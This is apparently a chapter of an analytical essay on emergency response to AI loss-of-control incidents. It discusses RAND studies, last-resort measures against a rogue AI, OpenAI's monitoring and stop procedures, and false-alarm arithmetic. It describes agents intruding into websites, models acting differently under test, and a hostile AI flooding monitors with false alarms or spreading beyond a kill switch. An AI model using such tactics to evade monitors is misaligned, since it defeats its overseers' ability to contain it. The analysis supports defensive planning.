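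Nuclear weapons offer some evidence about the middle of the sequence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed an opponent's red line. Two automated defences could cause inadvertent escalation even if both worked as designed, and their speed could leave people little time to interrupt. But Horowitz and his colleagues knew of no war that had started by accident, although accidents had raised tensions many times, and they expected that well-used automation could give leaders more time to decide. This record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from a period when people made the important decisions and machines acted more slowly.

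An accident should be easier to survive than a plot because no one is trying to keep it going. Even Morris wanted to stop his worm, whereas a hostile AI would resist any attempt to stop it and might pursue the survivors. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has to explain why people who live far apart, in very different conditions, would all fail to adapt. An accident would have to cause all of those failures without anyone directing it.

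That protection is weaker against a gradual loss of control. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take those decisions back. Each step might seem reasonable to the organisation that took it, and there might never be a disaster alarming enough to make anyone change direction.

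## Can a coordinated response be made to fail safely?

Whether a surprise turns into a catastrophe depends partly on the emergency response, which can have accidents of its own. A response fails safely if its mistakes do limited harm that people can undo. Train brakes are designed to fail safely. Air pressure holds them off, so a broken hose stops the train.

Responding to a hostile AI would be more complicated. Someone has to detect the AI, the people in charge have to agree that the threat is real, and someone needs the authority to act. Companies and countries have to act together, and people have to restore whatever the attack or the response has damaged.

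### Detection, agreement and authority

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines how ready governments and companies are for a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test. Companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

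In August 2026, more than a year later, OpenAI was still working on some of these problems. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised a severity scale for deciding when staff must escalate a problem, and clearer rules on who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

News of an incident can also travel slowly between countries. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics website on 18 June 2026, and the prime minister raised the matter publicly on 24 September. The agent reached no personal information, so the delay probably did little harm, but a hostile AI could do a great deal in three months. Somani and her colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

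Agreeing on who is responsible may take longer than noticing the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. In the scenario, attributing it to AI agents took about a week. A government that blamed a rival country during that week might retaliate against a state whose help it needed.

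Some governments have put AI on their lists of emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Such a listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not settle how they would respond to an AI running in several countries at once.

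### The last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider desperate measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would usually do less damage.

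| Option | Possible effect on the AI | Damage to people | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Disables computers or their power supply | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation | How well buildings would shield the computers |
| Global Internet shutdown | Slows its copying and coordination | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and transport | Whether the AI could find other routes |
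| Specialised AI tools | Take its computing power or delete it | The tools might themselves get out of control | Whether anyone could build tools that work |

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake these for the start of a war.

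Shutting down the Internet would also be hard. One method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of those operators are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. That looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American and the rest are in allied countries. But other computers store copies, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, which most people cannot do. Physically disconnecting everything would mean shutting down more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links.

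Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the Internet. In the retry model, a shutdown lowers the AI's chance of completing each step but may also lower the exposure probability. Suppose it cuts the success rate of each of ten steps from 75 to 70 per cent, and the exposure probability from 50 to 10 per cent because people can no longer share what they see. The AI's chance of eventual success then rises from 11 to 23 per cent.

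The AI tools would be programs with narrow abilities. Some would copy themselves onto the machines the AI was using and compete with it for computing power, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer regards these tools as speculative.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, and that countries need to plan together before a crisis. His analysis is preliminary and covers only extreme cases, so it doesn't show that a response would fail earlier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Preparing for the impossible cases means investing now to limit what an AI could attack, since no later response would work.

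### Speed and slack

The cheapest time to stop a hostile AI is while it is still running on its developer's computers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set out a procedure for doing this:

1. Monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding any.
2. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour.
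3. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

If each stage takes as long as OpenAI allows, the stop comes about an hour after the first sign of trouble. On 19 July 2026 responders took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. An hour would probably have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of confidential data and the first command that agents ran on the company's servers. An hour would be too slow against an attack that did its damage in minutes. Cutting the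 30 minutes to five would help in that case, but would leave responders less time to find out whether the alert was real.

Like the train brake, Control Room stops the models' output if it goes down itself. But if it recorded only that it had given the order, not whether the models had stopped, it could mislead people as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island did. Responders would therefore need separate evidence that the models had stopped, preferably from equipment the models could not reach.

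A central switch also couples the systems connected to it. A false command could halt all of OpenAI's research at once, and an attacker could disable Control Room to stop models that were helping the defenders. These risks seem acceptable for research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and computing power. They would be harder to accept in a hospital that relied on AI to monitor its patients. The switch cannot stop a copy that has escaped to somebody else's computers.

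Companies are sometimes willing to stop on a larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models a day after disclosing that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. But both decisions followed months of bad publicity, so they are weak evidence of how a company would react to an early, ambiguous warning sign.

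### A thousand false alarms

Fast responses produce many mistakes when real attacks are rare. Suppose a company carries out a million AI runs, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average it raises

10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,010 alerts.

Only about ten of these, or 1 per cent, are real. The monitor is very accurate, but there are 99,999 harmless runs for every dangerous one.

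If the company stops every flagged run automatically, it stops about 1,000 harmless runs and misses an average of 0.1 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than about 101 times as much harm as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes $10,000 of computing, stopping a dangerous run has to prevent at least about $1.01 million of harm. Stopping a run that might break into another company could easily be worthwhile. Automatically disconnecting a power station might not be, because a needless disconnection could itself put people in danger.

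The company could instead require a person to approve each stop. If each review takes 30 minutes, 1,010 alerts take 505 hours. That is manageable over a year, but if all the alerts arrive in one day, the company needs 21 people reviewing them around the clock. Reviewers would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might start dismissing alerts too easily, as the guards at Y-12 did.

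Whether a coordinated response fails safely depends heavily on what happens to alerts that nobody has time to review. Suppose reviewers examine only half the alerts. Among those, they recognise every false alarm but wrongly dismiss one real alert in five.

| Rule | Harmless runs stopped | Dangerous runs that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert stops the run | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A run stops only if a person approves | 0 | 6.0 |
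| A run stops unless a person clears it | 500 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is closest to the last row. When reviewers fall behind, the company loses some research time, but if stopping a run required approval, most of the dangerous runs would continue. The 30-minute rule depends on staff following it even after hundreds of false alarms, and they would be under pressure to make exceptions.

Managers may also make the monitor less sensitive. If it flags only 0.01 per cent of harmless runs but catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones, alerts fall from 1,010 to 109, while the average number of dangerous runs it misses rises from 0.1 to 1. This might be sensible if people investigate 109 alerts much more carefully than 1,010, but the company would have to test whether they do.

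A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms 99 per cent of the real alerts and only 0.1 per cent of the false ones, about ten real alerts and one false alarm remain. But a harmless run that looks odd may set off both monitors. If the second one confirms a tenth of the false alarms, about 100 false alarms remain, and only 9 per cent of the confirmed alerts are real.

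The police in South Wales had a similar proportion of false alarms when they used face recognition at 15 public events. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) reports that they caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of the alerts were right. He thinks officers could use such a system reliably if they checked every alert carefully, but doubts that an officer could use one reliably in a body camera when facing somebody who might be armed. False alarms would be equally common, but the officer would have no time to check them.

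An intelligent attacker could make the problem worse by setting off false alarms on purpose. It might hide a dangerous run among them, or exhaust the reviewers before its real attempt. If the rule is to stop every run that hasn't been cleared, flooding the monitor with false alarms would halt the attacker's runs along with everyone else's. Flooding could still be a good tactic for an attacker that already had a copy elsewhere and wanted to disrupt the defenders.

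### Central control or local judgement?

Perrow thought that systems like nuclear plants, which are both tightly coupled and interactively complex, put conflicting demands on the people who run them. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to debate and everybody has to carry out prepared steps in the right order. Interactive complexity requires local judgement, because the people nearest a problem are the most likely to work out what is wrong, and the prepared steps may not suit it. Operators can run a dam centrally, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments, but a nuclear plant needs central control and local judgement at the same time.

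An emergency response to AI would have the same difficulty. One central team could stop models in many places before a problem spread, but it might misread a situation that local engineers understood. If every team decided for itself, some would act too late, and an AI could move to whichever network was slowest to respond.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations would answer that authority can move to whoever knows most. According to Dietterich's summary of their findings, teams in these organisations rehearse for surprises, practise combining familiar procedures in new ways, and quickly form groups to deal with unfamiliar problems. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. The organisations also share reports of near misses widely, hoping that somebody with the right knowledge will see them. Sharing reports this way might have helped OpenAI after one team saw the agents'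 notes in May 2026.

Part of the dilemma disappears if many people can pause a system but only a few can restart it or do something irreversible. An engineer who notices a strange run could stop it at once, and senior staff could take longer to decide what to do next. American nuclear forces had a similar arrangement in 1980, when crews started their engines on a warning but could not launch an attack. This approach works best when a pause is harmless. Pilots cannot halt an aircraft in mid-air, and even a precaution can alarm another country. If a government abruptly cut its networks off from the rest of the world, its rivals might wonder what it was about to do.

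Rehearsal is harder when the responders belong to different organisations. Rival companies may be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses, and governments may not want to show an opponent how they would respond. They could still agree in advance on whom to call, what evidence to share and which systems each would isolate. Exercises would show whether those agreements worked, though they could not reproduce an AI that adapted to the response. Somani and her colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers and closer coordination between countries.

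The rule that authority should go to whoever knows most raises another problem if that is an AI system. Dietterich proposed that AI systems should monitor the people they work with for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, and have the power to halt operations. That power could be useful in a factory, but it would let any compromised system stop people from containing a hostile AI.

### Is humanity loosely coupled?

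People might recover even if the official response failed. In RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk, Vermeer and two colleagues emphasised that humans are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet, so killing everyone would be extremely difficult even with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, though they did not rule it out. In his later paper, Vermeer writes that an AI able to threaten humanity on that scale would probably have deep access to important systems, goals that put people in danger, and the ability to survive without human maintenance. Defenders could try to deny an AI that access and keep it dependent on people.

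The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and adapt to it. They are wary of confining powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because this would create single points of failure. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

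This is a good reason to think that one accident or attack would not destroy humanity. It is a weaker reason to think that an AI could not take over, because scattered people could survive without being able to remove it from power. Resilience also depends on people having time to adapt. They can learn what to repair from repeated incidents, but a hostile AI might avoid causing any until it was ready.

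Humanity is also more tightly coupled than a map of where people live suggests. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of Internet traffic between continents. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in one Virginia county handled 50 to 70 per cent of all Internet traffic in 2016. Distant organisations often buy from the same suppliers, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. If they also rely on the same few AI models, one flaw or hidden aim could affect all of them at once. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including on hospitals and water plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell AI or security services, so they have a commercial interest in the warning, but they are also likely to know more than most about the danger.

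People can restore some of the slack. A hospital can keep paper procedures and practise using them. A company can deliberately keep offline copies of its data, a protection that Maersk had only by luck. A water plant can keep running through an Internet outage if its staff can operate it by hand. These precautions cost money on ordinary days, when they seem to achieve nothing, and a competitor without them may look more efficient until something goes wrong.

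### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A coordinated response is now being attempted, although to weaknesses that AI has found rather than to an escaped AI. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They had told the American government first. They described no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods.

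The solution is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The new American standards use different mathematics and do not share the older methods' weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American government networks, urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

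Detection seems to have gone well. Two companies found the problem before any publicly known attack, and the government heard about it promptly. Agreement is harder, because most of the organisations that have to act cannot see the evidence. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the Internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal" but could not give all the details. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat. Keeping the methods secret makes them harder for attackers to copy, but it also leaves hospitals and banks less able to judge how much disruption to accept for a faster change.

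Authority is also uneven, since the NSA addressed its advice to the people responsible for national security systems, while the eight companies could only encourage everyone else and named no deadline. Many organisations will have to replace cryptography deep inside equipment they did not build. Hurrying may introduce new faults or cut off older machines that cannot use the new methods, but waiting gives attackers longer to find the weaknesses for themselves. Two companies have already found them independently, which suggests that others could.

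The move to quantum-resistant encryption could also create a new common cause of failure if everyone depends on the same few standards and somebody later finds a flaw in them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore emphasises agility, the ability to replace one method with another without rebuilding the whole system. Agility gives defenders slack to correct a bad choice of algorithm.

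As of 5 December, nobody can tell whether enough organisations will move in time. Responding is easier than it would be against a hostile AI, since the weaknesses will not change in response to the repair. But some of the harm may already be irreversible. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and changing the cryptography will not protect the copies they already have.
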